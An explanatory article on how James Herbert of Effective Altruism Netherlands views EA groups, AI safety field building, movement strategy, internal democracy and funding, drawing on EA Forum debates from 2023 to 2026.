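# James Herbert on effective altruism groups and AI safety field building

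## Who is James Herbert, and what is the dispute about EA groups and AI safety?

James Herbert co-directs Effective Altruism Netherlands (EAN) with Ricardo van Mildert. EAN is the national organisation that builds and supports the country's effective altruism community. Herbert studied liberal arts in the United Kingdom and then philosophy in the Netherlands, and worked as a consultant on EU-funded urban socioeconomic development projects before joining EAN. Since 2023 he has written on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about what effective altruism groups are for. Many others in the movement were asking the same question in those years, mostly because of AI, and EAN has had to answer it in practice.

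Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and acts on them. Its groups, in universities, cities and whole countries, bring people in and support them by running introductory courses, holding meetings and retreats, and advising members on careers and giving. In principle the groups are cause-neutral, meaning they stay open to whichever problem proves most important rather than committing in advance to one, such as AI risk or global poverty. A student who takes an introductory course may end up funding malaria nets, campaigning against factory farms or working on AI.

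AI safety field building has a narrower aim. It increases the number, skill and coordination of people reducing risks from advanced AI, whether or not they care about effective altruism. Research fellowships, technical courses and university reading groups are typical forms. It seems to work, at least by the account of the people it reached. When the field's biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, put the question to several hundred people working on AI safety, more than 60% named a particular field-building project among the main influences on their choice of career, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. (Such answers cannot show what the same people would have done without the project.)

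### How the two became entangled

Global health and animal welfare were established fields before EA existed, but AI safety largely grew up within EA. Tom Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, asked whether the EA community should keep growing the AI safety field or become distinct from it, and tentatively preferred that each grow outwards into new fields "rather than into eachother". One commenter under his post noted that EA spent roughly $400 million on global health in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health. Without EA, that field would have lost well under 1% of its money, while AI safety would have lost a much larger share.

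Another commenter, Michael Plant, compared EA to a university, where people learn what the options are, find theirs, and leave to work on it. On this view, AI safety was always going to form its own ecosystem, and EA would carry on with the next cohort.

Two events forced campus organisers with limited time to choose between promoting effective altruism (EA) and promoting AI safety. In late 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid the crimes of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA donor, and the movement's reputation suffered. At about the same time, chatbots made AI a general concern.

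### The case for separate AI safety groups

Kuhan Jeyapragasan made the fullest early argument for choosing AI safety field building over EA community building (CB) in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023). He drew on his time running an EA group at Stanford and then helping to set up AI safety groups in Boston. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as EA programmes with similar levels of outreach. The gap widened when he counted only applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen winners and top performers of international competitions, together with students who had significant research experience, took part in the AI programmes, while very few such people joined the EA ones. He thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with somewhat smaller ratios.

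His explanation is mostly about who a group attracts. A specific topic draws people who already know something about it, and it gives graduate students and professors a reason to attend. Organisers also have to learn the subject, which prepares them to do the work themselves later. He did not think EA would lose much, because anyone trying to reduce the risk as far as possible has to compare approaches, which is a habit EA groups try to teach. In his experience, many people already working full-time on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) were not mainly motivated by impartial altruism. Requiring an interest in EA would needlessly turn some of them away.

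Herbert acknowledged that the figures are anecdotal, and an application is only an early sign of interest. He also assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good, so the comparison will not persuade someone who doubts that. Two of the hesitations he listed matter more than the small sample. First, many of the people he expected to have the most impact would not have joined an AI safety group at first; they came in through EA and switched to AI later. Second, some recruits might end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. He guessed that field building would be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten such researchers for every safety researcher, because so many people were racing ahead anyway, and he thought the actual ratio was far better. Several commenters were more worried. They knew of graduates interested in AI safety who had taken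 ordinary AI development jobs or were applying for them alongside safety jobs.

Jeyapragasan wanted more resources for AI safety groups at the margin, but still thought EA groups were very valuable. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, made a similar recommendation in 2023 out of nearly the opposite worry. He wanted to separate the two to protect EA. He was replying to *University EA groups need fixing*, in which a former student organiser complained that every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had converged on AI safety. People often encounter MacAskill's argument under Barnes's post because a commenter there, Gemma Paterson, quoted it at length.

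MacAskill attributed the problem to the incentives of local group organisers, who want their groups to succeed and can count new AI safety researchers far more easily than people who have thought hard about the world's problems and reached their own conclusions. His best guess was that AI safety was now big enough, and had so much attention, that it should have its own movement. EA could then go back to being about a question with several possible answers. He feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA", which he called a major loss even though he wanted significantly more resources for AI safety. EA would still be worth having if AI progress slowed, if AI risk stopped being neglected or if the case for working on it proved wrong in important ways.

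There were drawbacks on the AI side as well. David Nash commented on the same post that he had met someone at a large EA conference in London in 2023 who had completed an AI safety fellowship without realising that such conferences discussed AI safety.

Professional organisers of EA groups mostly accepted the new AI safety groups but still defended EA groups. Rob Gledhill (2023) wrote *Why EA Community building* for readers unsure whether EA was still the right thing to build. He worked on the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the international organisation that runs EA conferences and the Forum. He hoped AI safety groups would keep growing. His reasons for continuing to build EA included its record (42% of respondents to a 2020 survey of effective altruists and longtermists mentioned local groups) and a wish to have people with EA values among the decision makers when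 AI reaches its critical period. The application figures from MIT don't count against the second reason, because it concerns what decision makers believe.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

A campus can have separate groups for effective altruism and AI safety, but a central organisation with one website and one name has less room to divide its work this way. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers service, announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well (Niel Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

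80,000 Hours argued that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. Laws and norms for AGI did not yet exist, so people who acted early could shape them. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had not organised itself accordingly, and it lacked the staff to cover AI properly as well as everything else. Older articles on other causes would stay online, and the job board would still list other roles, but with a higher bar. New articles would be judged by the question "How much does this work help make AI go better?" 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and said that it would do less general EA community building and that other causes would become more neglected as a result.

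A Forum user who posts as Rockwell thought the new direction was valuable but objected to 80,000 Hours being the organisation to take it. Its old service had been refined over thirteen years, ranked high in search results and had its readers' trust, and newer projects could not replace those advantages quickly. Rockwell would have preferred a sister organisation for AGI, with at least a lean version of the broad service continuing under the old name. Part of the objection holds even if AGI is five years away. The world would then need its nuclear and pandemic specialists to do their best work now, whether or not they accept the forecast, and a service devoted to AGI might never reach them.

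80,000 Hours acknowledged in its reply that narrowing its focus might lose its traditional audience and could even reduce its impact on AI. But it said that staying broad would mean missing audiences it had never reached and keeping a website that did not convey how urgent its staff thought the problem was. A separate site remained possible, but the immediate decision was what to do with existing staff and pages. This is a fair answer to the question of how one organisation should use its staff's time, but Rockwell had asked who would then run the broad entry point. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours could only point to other organisations, including Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and CEA.

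In 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its AGI forecast but kept its strategy. After January it edited its copy of the announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, changing "by 2030" to "within the next decade", and added a note saying it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Yet in *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, 80,000 Hours (2026) still ranks the dangers of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It also describes itself there as cause-neutral, on the grounds that it would change course if its view of the most pressing problem changed. This is consistent, but the neutrality applies to how the organisation sets its strategy, and a visitor who wants help choosing between causes will find mostly AI-related new material.

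### EA as a movement for the age of AGI

By autumn 2025, MacAskill was dissatisfied with both of the futures people were proposing for EA. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) described one camp that regarded EA as a legacy movement that could now fade because AI safety had its own institutions, and another that wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill proposed a "third way", in which EA would make the transition to a world with AGI a major part of its identity and address much more than what people usually mean by AI safety. His examples included the moral status and rights of AI systems, the character that companies give them, AI-assisted coups, the effects of AI on public reasoning, and the governance of space.

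He suggested that perhaps 30% or more of an EA curriculum should cover causes outside the classic ones, and that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on them for now, rising to 30% or more. He argued that these causes were neglected. Technical AI safety already had well-funded fellowships and, at some employers, starting packages he put at around $1 million a year including equity, while there were almost no routes into the other areas. He thought those areas particularly suited people who reason carefully about strange moral questions and change their minds quickly.

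MacAskill applied this to student groups. He supposed that the typical member is 20 and needs three years before contributing anything meaningful to AI safety. That member would start in 2028, leaving only a few years of useful work if AGI arrives when he expects, and almost none if it comes sooner. Questions about AI rights or the distribution of power will still be open after AGI arrives. So he thought the shift on campuses from EA groups to AI safety groups was probably a mistake, at least in its extent. He acknowledged a strong counterargument, that AI safety was booming and a university with only an EA group would miss out on that growth, and he said the answer depended on the particular group. He advised universities to have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events on preparing for AGI, and AI safety groups to broaden their own programmes too.

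This differs from his 2023 comment, though less than it seems to. He still assumes that AI safety has its own institutions, but he has changed his view of how EA should use the room this leaves. He admits that his plan has a practical weakness. The new areas have few organisations and jobs, so for a while most people who become interested will have to follow other careers while they wait. A commenter also objected that EA does much of its good through people who stay in a field for decades, and that moving them to the next idea too soon wastes what they have built. MacAskill replied that a movement with the wrong priorities loses a meaningful share of the good it could have done.

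In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Arden Koehler (2025), who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours but was speaking personally, argued that because so little is known about which interventions help, the field needs people who can judge for themselves and correct course, rather than just more staff for a settled plan. It also needs people who reason in openly moral terms, partly because AI raises new questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights, and partly because people in AI face strong pressures from money, status and politics. A moral community rewards its members for resisting those pressures. In Koehler's view, EA meets both needs tolerably well, and the professional AI safety community meets them less well because its drive to look normal discourages explicit moral argument.

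Koehler acknowledged that the comparison with other communities was based on limited knowledge of them, and that trying to bring these qualities into the AI safety community instead was a reasonable strategy. An anonymous reader of the draft suggested that EA materials may have their effect mostly by attracting people who already think this way, and only a little by teaching them. Koehler disagreed. If the reader was right, an AI safety group that recruited for the same traits could get much of the benefit without the EA name.

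MacAskill has since moved closer to that position on the name, though not on the substance. In an interview that Rob Wiblin (2026) published as *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill repeated the case for EA thinking in the age of AGI and said some alignment researchers had told him it applied to their work too. But he told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't making an argument about the brand. He said that he thinks women should vote but doesn't call himself a suffragette, and that people could describe themselves however they liked as long as the mindset survived.

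The idea of EA as a legacy movement also looks weaker than it did. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that CEA's programmes engaged 25% more people in 2025 than the year before. In March 2026, Matt Reardon was looking for a co-founder for a project to revive in-person EA communities. Funders have not clearly separated EA community building from AI safety field building either. Asya Bergal (2026) wrote *The case for AI safety capacity building work* to interest more people in work that she and colleagues at Coefficient Giving rated very highly, and her list of organisations doing it includes technical training programmes, university groups and CEA.

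## What kind of movement does Herbert want effective altruism to be?

Herbert wants EA to spend more of its effort on people outside the movement. He reached this view by asking how a movement like EA changes anything, a question that usually doesn't come up in the argument about AI safety. Writing for himself rather than for EAN in 2023, he described EA as an attempt at social change that aims to get more people to use evidence and reason when they try to do good. A movement can pursue such an aim in several ways, and he called the split of effort among them its social change portfolio.

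### The social change portfolio

Herbert took four approaches from a briefing on social change and illustrated them with historical cases. He estimated that about 60% of the American civil rights movement's effort went into movement support: the Montgomery bus boycott, the March on Washington and other mass actions that put pressure on the government. Another 20% went into building up civil rights law and advocacy as a field. The rest was split equally between building ties among organisations, politicians and celebrities and getting organisations to give up discriminatory practices. He then made a similar estimate for EA.

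| Approach | What it involves | Civil rights movement | EA in 2023 | Herbert's preference for EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement support | Grassroots mobilisation and public campaigns | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Field building | Research, methods and training | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Network development | Ties among people and organisations | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Uptake of practices | Getting existing organisations to work differently | 10% | 5% | 10% |

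Field building here means developing effective altruism itself as a field of research and practice, which is different from AI safety field building.

Herbert said his estimate of EA's current split rested on "little more than vibes" and just over a year of running EAN, and his preferred split was tentative, so the direction of the change matters more than the figures. Networking would lose more than half its share, with the largest part going to research and methods and only five points to movement support. MacAskill had recently written that EA should aspire to be a field, like medicine or economics, rather than a social movement. Herbert's preferred split moves some way towards that, but he also wanted the movement to grow.

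One commenter would not have changed EA's approach to networking, having got a lot out of meeting other people in EA. Herbert agreed that networks were useful. But when he talked to other effective altruists, he often wanted to ask whether they had sought an opinion from someone outside EA, and he took this as a sign that they spent too much time with each other. He also thought EA was missing many people who could help it, especially beyond Europe and the English-speaking countries. So he wanted to expand the introductory course enormously. About 60 people had completed it in the Netherlands in 2021 and around 400 in 2022, and he thought EA should aim for thousands. The course does not seem to have grown that way, since he used a figure of 87 completions when he calculated in 2026 how much EAN spent to gain each participant.

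Herbert's case for cutting networking also depends on what he means by the word. In his first account, he meant ties among effective altruists. By December 2023, in *How can EA bring about the social change it desires?* (Herbert, 2023), he meant relationships with other organisations, academics and policymakers. Cutting those relationships would make EA more inward-looking, which is the opposite of what he wanted.

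The same commenter asked whether a student who decides to earn money and give it away, instead of researching global priorities, has joined the movement or the field. Herbert replied that it depends on where the money goes. A gift to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, builds the field of EA, and a gift to CEA supports the movement and its networks. A gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, instead builds the field of global health and development. Herbert added that the donor is still an effective altruist, because it is enough to use evidence and reason in one's own choices.

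Herbert did not extend this rule to AI safety, but it would imply that someone who funds AI safety research, or leaves an EA group to do it, is building AI safety and not EA. The group's courses would still count as EA work because they teach people the approach, but the research its graduates go on to do would not.

It is harder to say whether policy work counts as EA's kind of social change. Herbert's example of the uptake of practices was the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that persuades governments to restrict lead paint. But a government can restrict lead paint without learning to compare causes, just as a family can receive a bed net without learning to do so. If the lead campaign counts, an AI safety law that came out of EA research presumably would too.

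### From lifestyle movement to social movement

In August 2023, Herbert (2023) argued in *James Herbert's Quick takes*, a collection of his short Forum posts, that EA was turning from a lifestyle movement into a social movement. A lifestyle movement works through its members' personal choices, which in early EA mostly meant where to donate and what career to follow. By 2023, effective altruists were also lobbying for policies, researching large-scale problems and founding organisations. This work takes coordination, and Herbert thought it required leaders to deal with outsiders and bring in a wider range of people.

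Joseph Lemien, a Forum user, asked what taking this shift seriously would look like in practice. Herbert replied that funders of community building mainly looked for longtermist career changes, meaning moves into work that protects the long-run future, such as reducing risks from AI or engineered pandemics. This, he said, encouraged groups to keep working like a lifestyle movement. He wanted funders to give more weight to passive support, for example whether the public was becoming more sympathetic to the movement and whether its ideas were getting more attention.

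In another comment, also in a personal capacity, Herbert attributed the incentive to how groups were funded. Most national EA groups got nearly all their money from CEA, which got nearly all of its money from a longtermist programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Groups therefore had a reason to favour longtermist work over global health or animal welfare, and nobody knew whether the community wanted that. Herbert proposed counting more things, whereas MacAskill's remedy for a similar problem was to give AI safety its own movement.

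The complaint is fair, but Herbert draws the line between lifestyle and social change too sharply. A consultant who moves into a ministry's AI unit has made a personal career choice and may also change the law. A funder can at least check that the move happened, whereas nobody can easily trace a shift in public opinion to one group's events.

Herbert also wanted effective altruism to do more mobilising, which reaches many people lightly, and less organising, which engages a few people deeply. His best evidence, from November 2023, was the Tien Procent Club ("Ten Percent Club"), a volunteer group that holds a large social event about every three months. Its biggest event had drawn 400 people, typically professionals in their thirties and forties, and the format had spread from Amsterdam to Rotterdam and Utrecht without outside funding. Four people had named the club when they signed up to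 give part of their income, two of them for a trial period. On that basis, Herbert credited the club with roughly $44,000 in donations to effective charities. He acknowledged that attendance is not the same as impact and that the club had help from Rutger Bregman, a prominent Dutch writer who later launched the School for Moral Ambition. The results also concern giving, and don't show that a talk for 400 people moves anyone into AI safety research, which is the sort of outcome funders were counting.

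Herbert was going against the usual advice. When he started at EAN, people told him not to bother with events like these, and he found the same preference for deep engagement in CEA's guidance and in Kuhan Jeyapragasan's lessons from running the Stanford group. OllieBase, another commenter, thought the guidance left room for simple events, since they take little effort and free up time for the keenest members. Herbert still wanted an even mix of simple events and deep engagement. He suspected that the advice suited students better than professionals, because students have time and are already going through an intense social experience.

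### The Politico thread

AI policy was a harder case for Herbert's preference for breadth. In September 2023 Politico published a fairly negative article about EA's influence on British politics, after running similar ones about Brussels. Herbert thought EA made such coverage more likely by concentrating on the inside game (seeking change through people in positions of influence) at the expense of the outside game (seeking it through broad public support). He granted that the inside game was cost-effective in the short term, but thought the articles might make officials wary of associating with EA, which could eventually keep it from getting the policies it wanted.

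After six days of argument he reduced the disagreement to four questions and gave his own answers:

1. Does the inside game expose EA to the charge that it is part of a conspiracy? Yes.
2. Could that charge undermine EA's work? Yes.
3. If EA moved some effort to the outside game, would critics dismiss it as an uninformed mob and do just as much damage? No, or at least not any time soon.
4. Is it unquestionably acceptable to guide society without broader participation? No.

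The last is a moral claim that does not depend on the other three. Herbert's gut feeling was that there was a good chance that steering society from a narrow base was simply wrong, regardless of which strategy best reduced existential risk.

Daniel_Eth, a Forum user, saw the article mostly as a product of success, arguing that critics will call one influential person a would-be tyrant, a small group a conspiracy and a large group a mob. If Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had dismissed AI risk, Daniel_Eth argued, journalists would have written about the Silicon Valley accelerationists behind him. Daniel_Eth agreed that EA should have more of an outside game but did not expect this to bring gentler coverage. Herbert could not recall many reputable outlets describing Black Lives Matter, Extinction Rebellion or #MeToo as uninformed mobs. Daniel_Eth replied that conservative outlets did so all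 the time. Herbert cited a YouGov ranking of the most trusted American news sources, in which Fox ranks low, and Daniel_Eth pointed out that among Republicans Fox ranked second, behind the Weather Channel.

Daniel_Eth has the stronger argument about the United States. A definition of "reputable" that excludes the outlets one of the two main parties trusts is little use to anyone who needs laws passed. But the thread began with London and Brussels, and Daniel_Eth acknowledged that the point might apply less in Britain. Herbert had also accepted from the start that influence attracts criticism; he was asking which criticism does the most harm. He had some evidence on this from his own experience. The host of an event in Brussels had once asked him to hide that he worked for EAN, fearing that opponents would use the connection. Many effective altruists he knew in policy felt they should keep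 their involvement secret, and another commenter had heard the same about the United States. These are anecdotes, but when people hide their affiliation, they make a story about covert influence easier to believe.

A commenter called harfe thought a few negative articles mattered less than the British government taking existential risk from AI much more seriously than harfe would have expected a year earlier. Herbert replied that Politico was perhaps the most influential news source for decision-makers in the EU. Chris Leong accepted that this made the article a bigger problem than it seemed, but doubted that it did nearly as much harm as the British government's engagement did good. Leong wanted EA to stick mostly to the inside game and, as a lesser priority, to produce more books and podcasts and reach out to whichever side of politics was turning hostile. Herbert suspected that they broadly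 agreed and asked for percentages, but Leong did not give any.

Leong and harfe look right about the immediate trade-off. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an AI Safety Institute, so the coverage did not deter ministers. But Herbert was worried about the longer run, and one government's behaviour over a few months is not enough to tell whether he was right.

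Leong and harfe mostly left his moral question unanswered because they were arguing about results. They could reply that elected ministers made the decisions, and that advising ministers is an ordinary part of democratic politics. Herbert would then have to explain how EA's advice differs from any other lobby's. The secrecy he described might be the difference, but then the remedy would be openness, and EA could be open without becoming a mass movement. Leong also mentioned surveys showing more public concern about AI than expected. If the public already shares the worry, the inside game doesn't impose it on anyone, although answering a survey is a weak form of participation.

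By 2026 an outside game on AI could draw on more public concern. Herbert shared American polling in which 80% of respondents said the harms of AI should be a government priority. It also showed a new partisan gap, with 80% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans concerned, mainly because concern had risen among Democrats. Leong had warned in 2023 about this kind of polarisation.

### Evidence from past movements

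Herbert has tested his preference against history once, in an exercise he called scrappy. In December 2023 he gave ChatGPT a list of sixteen episodes, from the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws to modern environmentalism, and asked it to identify the main approaches behind each and judge which had succeeded. Success meant a change of at least 15% in behaviour or beliefs, across more than a quarter of the population, with consequences lasting at least ten years. Nine episodes met this standard. Movement support played a part in seven of them, field building in five, the uptake of practices in two and network development in one. He took this as a point in favour of keeping the social movement side of EA strong.

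He also wrote that he had not checked any of it and begged someone competent to do the work properly. Some of the arithmetic is wrong (the shares he gives for the full list add up to 111%), but the definition of success is a bigger problem. It requires change in a quarter of the population, which favours mass movements over groups that work through elites. ChatGPT marked down the Fabian Society, the Mont Pelerin Society and the Federalist Society for lack of popular reach, while describing all three as influential among intellectuals, politicians or lawyers. These three are the closest parallels on the list to EA's inside game, so the exercise cannot show whether EA should pursue it. Herbert noticed part of the problem, since he thought neoliberalism, which the Mont Pelerin Society did much to promote, should count as a success.

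A better dataset might not help much. In *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, JamesÖz (2025) observed that advocacy groups with very different strategies all cite past movements in their support, and that most plausible theories of change have a case study that fits them.

### Who decides, and who pays

Herbert also wants effective altruists to have more say in their own institutions. In 2025, he objected when CEA changed the guiding principles on EA's introductory website without notice. His main example of a better arrangement is EA Norway. *Don't Panic About Democracy in EA* (Herbert and Bækkelie, 2025) describes how the group's 300 paying members hold a general assembly each year and elect a board, which holds the chief executive to account. Democracy had evidently not stopped the group from attracting steady funding or helping its members with careers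 and donations.

Patrick Gruban, a former co-director of EA Germany, which has a similar structure, was unconvinced. He said the general assembly had taken more work than running charities without members, and the members had contributed little to decisions. The people EA Germany was trying to reach were mostly at an earlier stage and were not members. Charlotte Darnell had watched members of another charity vote on matters they barely followed. Herbert replied that the post made only the modest claim that democracy can work reasonably well, and he cited a study of 305 environmental decisions in which participation generally improved the environmental standard of the outcome. The comparison is loose, because people who take part in a local environmental decision often have to live with the result, while most of those EA hopes to help, including animals and future generations, could never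 attend an assembly.

He has suggested taking the model further. Chu (2025), in *Debate Poll*, asked Forum users whether some EA leaders should be chosen by election, and Herbert thought, with "low confidence", that the idea was worth investigating. National members would elect their own boards and send delegates to an international assembly, which would elect CEA's board. Neel Nanda, another respondent, saw no reasonable way to decide who could vote. Herbert thought a small fee and some basic criteria would be enough, as they are for many associations.

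In a comment on a proposal to turn CEA into a membership society, Herbert acknowledged that democracy would probably have slowed EA's move from global health to longtermism, or even prevented it. If longtermism is true, he wrote, the delay would have been a disaster. A more democratic EA might therefore have taken up AI safety later.

Elections would also mean less while one donor pays for most of the movement. In May 2025 Herbert gave the Dutch mountaineering association as an example of funding from members. It has around 80,000 members in a very flat country and raises about €4 million a year from them. He estimated that an EA supporter paying €50 might cost €10 to €20 to support, leaving €30 to €40. Jason, a frequent commenter, doubted that many people would pay for so little in return and feared that charging for perks would put off people in their twenties, when most people discover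 EA. Herbert said he would keep the introductory courses free. Even on his figures, raising €200,000, slightly more than EAN's central budget, would take at least 5,000 supporters.

In 2026 Herbert argued that CEA should spend more on marketing and communications. From public information, he estimated that these took about 4% of its spending in 2025, or $0.8–0.9 million. He thought the share should be 10%, perhaps 15%, or $2–3 million, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours had spent on marketing each year since 2022. Most of the increase would come from the events budget, which made up about half of CEA's budget in 2023 and mainly serves people already in EA. This is close to his 2023 portfolio, with money moved from networking to communicating with people outside EA. He wanted EA organisations to explain themselves constantly, so that people would not first hear about EA from those who dislike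 it.

CEA replied that it lacked suitable staff, not money. Herbert had heard that it struggled to find people who were good at communications and also fully understood EA, and he thought it was being too perfectionist. It could hire agencies or contractors, or pay for communications staff in national groups. EAN stood to gain from that last option, though Herbert could also say that it had got good results from communications on a small budget. To test whether publicity works, he proposed calculating the cost per new participant in two ways, one counting only direct recruitment and the other also including general awareness. Publicity is probably bringing people in if spending on awareness rises and the broader figure stays level or falls, but probably not if the broader figure rises while the direct one stays flat.

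He also compared EA with more decentralised movements. In 2013 Amnesty International's national sections passed a little over a third of the money they raised to the international organisation, and Greenpeace has a similar arrangement. Because the sections fund the international organisation, they have a formal say in how it operates. In EA, most of the money for movement building comes from Coefficient Giving and passes down through CEA. Herbert could not find a published figure for how much of CEA's $21.8 million in operational spending in 2025 reached national and local groups. CEA's community building grants covered eleven organisations in 2026 and were closed to new applicants.

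## Does Herbert think EA groups should centre on AI safety?

Herbert has not answered this question directly. He didn't join the discussion when Bowerman announced 80,000 Hours' turn towards AGI in March 2025, or when MacAskill published his essay on EA in the age of AGI that October. His short Forum posts and replies from 2023 to 2025 don't settle it either. Judging by what he said about related questions and by what EAN does, he seems to want a broad group in which AI is the largest cause but well short of a majority. This evidence is not enough to class him as either for or against centring groups on AI safety.

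### Big EA and narrow EA

Herbert came closest to addressing this question in November 2023. He had asked EAN's WhatsApp community how large the Dutch EA community should ideally be. He expected the answers to split between 1,700 and 17,000 people, but 24 of the 28 voters chose more than 170,000, over 1% of the population. A Forum user called titotal pointed out that he had in effect asked whether it would be good for many people to share EA's values, which even EA's critics might accept. Herbert gave an example of the harder question, how to spend limited time. In early 2024 he could put 15% of his time into marketing and double the sign-ups for the introductory course, or he could use that time to develop a Dutch Existential Risk Initiative. He called the first option "big EA" and the second "narrow EA".

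Existential risk initiatives recruit people to work on threats such as AI and engineered pandemics, so this was nearly a choice between EA community building and AI safety field building. Herbert didn't say which he would pick, though he was arguing against narrow EA at the time. David Nash replied that a project can be narrow in its cause or in the number of people it tries to reach, and that an existential risk initiative could run a mass media campaign. Herbert answered that by "narrow" he meant trying to influence a small number of particularly influential people. His example of a broader project was the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risk through the media. He thought it had done a lot of good work, and suspected it had struggled to get money from the biggest EA funds because it addressed the general public rather than decision-makers.

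Herbert's complaint about narrowness is therefore mostly about audience. A group could work only on AI and still be broad in his sense, as long as it talked to the public. In much of his writing in favour of a bigger and more outward-looking EA, he doesn't say which causes it should put first.

### The Utrecht programme

He was more specific about causes in March 2024, when he posted a draft division of content for EAGxUtrecht, a regional EA conference planned for that July. The draft gave 35% of the programme to "neartermist" causes, which mainly help people and animals alive today, 45% to longtermist causes and 20% to "meta" topics such as how to start an organisation. Half of the longtermist share, or 22.5% of the programme, went to AI risk. Animal welfare got 60% of the neartermist share, or 21% of the programme.

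A commenter, miller-max, suggested different figures and asked for a programme that was "more cause-agnostic" or put more emphasis on priorities research, which compares causes.

| Topic | Herbert's draft | miller-max's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 22.5% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | 18% |
| Entrepreneurship skills | 17% | 8.5% |
| Biosecurity | 13.5% | 12% |
| Global health and development | 12.25% | 10.5% |
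| Nuclear risk | 4.5% | 4% |
| Priorities research | 1% | 20% |
| Everything else | 8.25% | 6.5% |

(The last column falls half a point short of 100% because miller-max moved priorities research out of the meta category without reassigning its old share.)

AI has the largest share of the draft programme, but only narrowly, and more than three-quarters of the programme is about other topics. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to centre EA on AI safety. miller-max did not object to AI in particular, since the suggested change would have reduced AI's share by only 2.5 percentage points. miller-max argued that individual causes already had their own conferences, while priorities research might not, and that this research came closest to EA's purpose of working out where resources do the most good.

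That is a good criticism of the draft, because a programme can cover many causes without helping anyone choose between them, and Herbert had set aside 1% for research that helps people choose. He said he had given entrepreneurship a large share to inspire people to start new projects, but he did not reply to miller-max's point. Another commenter wanted room for causes that EA had neglected, such as protecting liberal democracy.

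The figures were a first attempt, and some readers doubted that anyone could follow them. Larks, a frequent commenter, thought it would be hard to fill several 1% categories with fewer than 100 talks, and worried that quotas would lower the quality. When Herbert advertised the conference in June, he named six speakers. One worked on AI law and was to speak about careers in AI safety, while two were to speak about giving pledges, although effective giving had only a 1% share in the draft. Six speakers are too few to show much about the final balance, but he was clearly not promoting the conference as an AI event.

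### The School for Moral Ambition

In the same week, Herbert recommended Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition to anyone who wanted to see what "making EA enormous" might look like. The School encourages people to use their talents on large, neglected and solvable problems. One of its co-founders, Jan-Willem van Putten, had co-directed EAN. In the 90 days before its launch, the School gained 13,800 LinkedIn followers, while 80,000 Hours gained 1,200 and EAN gained 137. Herbert didn't call it an EA project, because its founders were trying to do something different.

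In January 2025, Chris Leong said the School's biggest problem was Bregman's tendency to downplay AI. Leong also said the School had mostly filled the gap for a mass movement, which weakened the case for making EA enormous. Leong thought EA would probably have to water down its ideas to compete for the same broad appeal, and would much rather have two movements with different strategies. Herbert replied "Oh yes I agree" to this second point but didn't respond to the remark about AI, so it is unclear whether he accepted it.

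His agreement qualifies his earlier enthusiasm for size. He probably meant that EA shouldn't soften its ideas to attract people the School can reach. He cannot have meant that EA should stop growing, because EAN spent much of 2025 advertising its introductory course, and in 2026 he wanted CEA to spend more on marketing. Wanting EA to keep its ideas intact would not commit him to AI safety, since EA could set itself apart just as well by comparing causes carefully as by specialising in one. Bregman also seems content with a division of labour. In a message MacAskill posted in October 2025, Bregman wrote that EA at its best would not appeal to all very talented people and that others could build movements for them, as he was trying to do.

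A few days after answering Leong, Herbert suggested that if the School had several counterparts, outsiders might start to see them all as one decentralised movement, even if each denied being part of EA. Independent AI safety groups could fit that description too, though Herbert was not writing about them. On this view, a city could have an AI safety group and an EA group without either having to absorb the other.

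### The guiding principles

Herbert's objection to the new guiding principles in November 2025 is weaker evidence, because it was mainly about procedure. The introductory essay on EA's main website had listed prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and a collaborative spirit. It now listed scope sensitivity (caring about how many individuals a problem affects), impartiality, scout mindset (trying to see things as they are) and recognition of trade-offs. Herbert found it odd that nobody had announced or discussed the change. In 2017, by contrast, a set of principles had come out of a somewhat deliberative process, and organisations were then invited to endorse them.

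Agnes Stenlund replied for CEA that several versions had been in circulation, and that CEA had changed the essay to match the principles it already used elsewhere. She said that leaving out the collaborative spirit altogether was a mistake, and that she had restored a paragraph about it. She could not speak for the choice of principles. Herbert thanked her for the context.

The change had not moved EA towards AI safety. The new list came from CEA's "principles-first" approach. When Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, introduced that approach, he said that EA is bigger than any one cause and is not the same as AI safety, longtermism or effective giving. His chief of staff repeated this under Bowerman's announcement to make clear that CEA would not follow 80,000 Hours. Herbert was therefore objecting to how CEA had introduced a list that was at least as cause-neutral as the old one.

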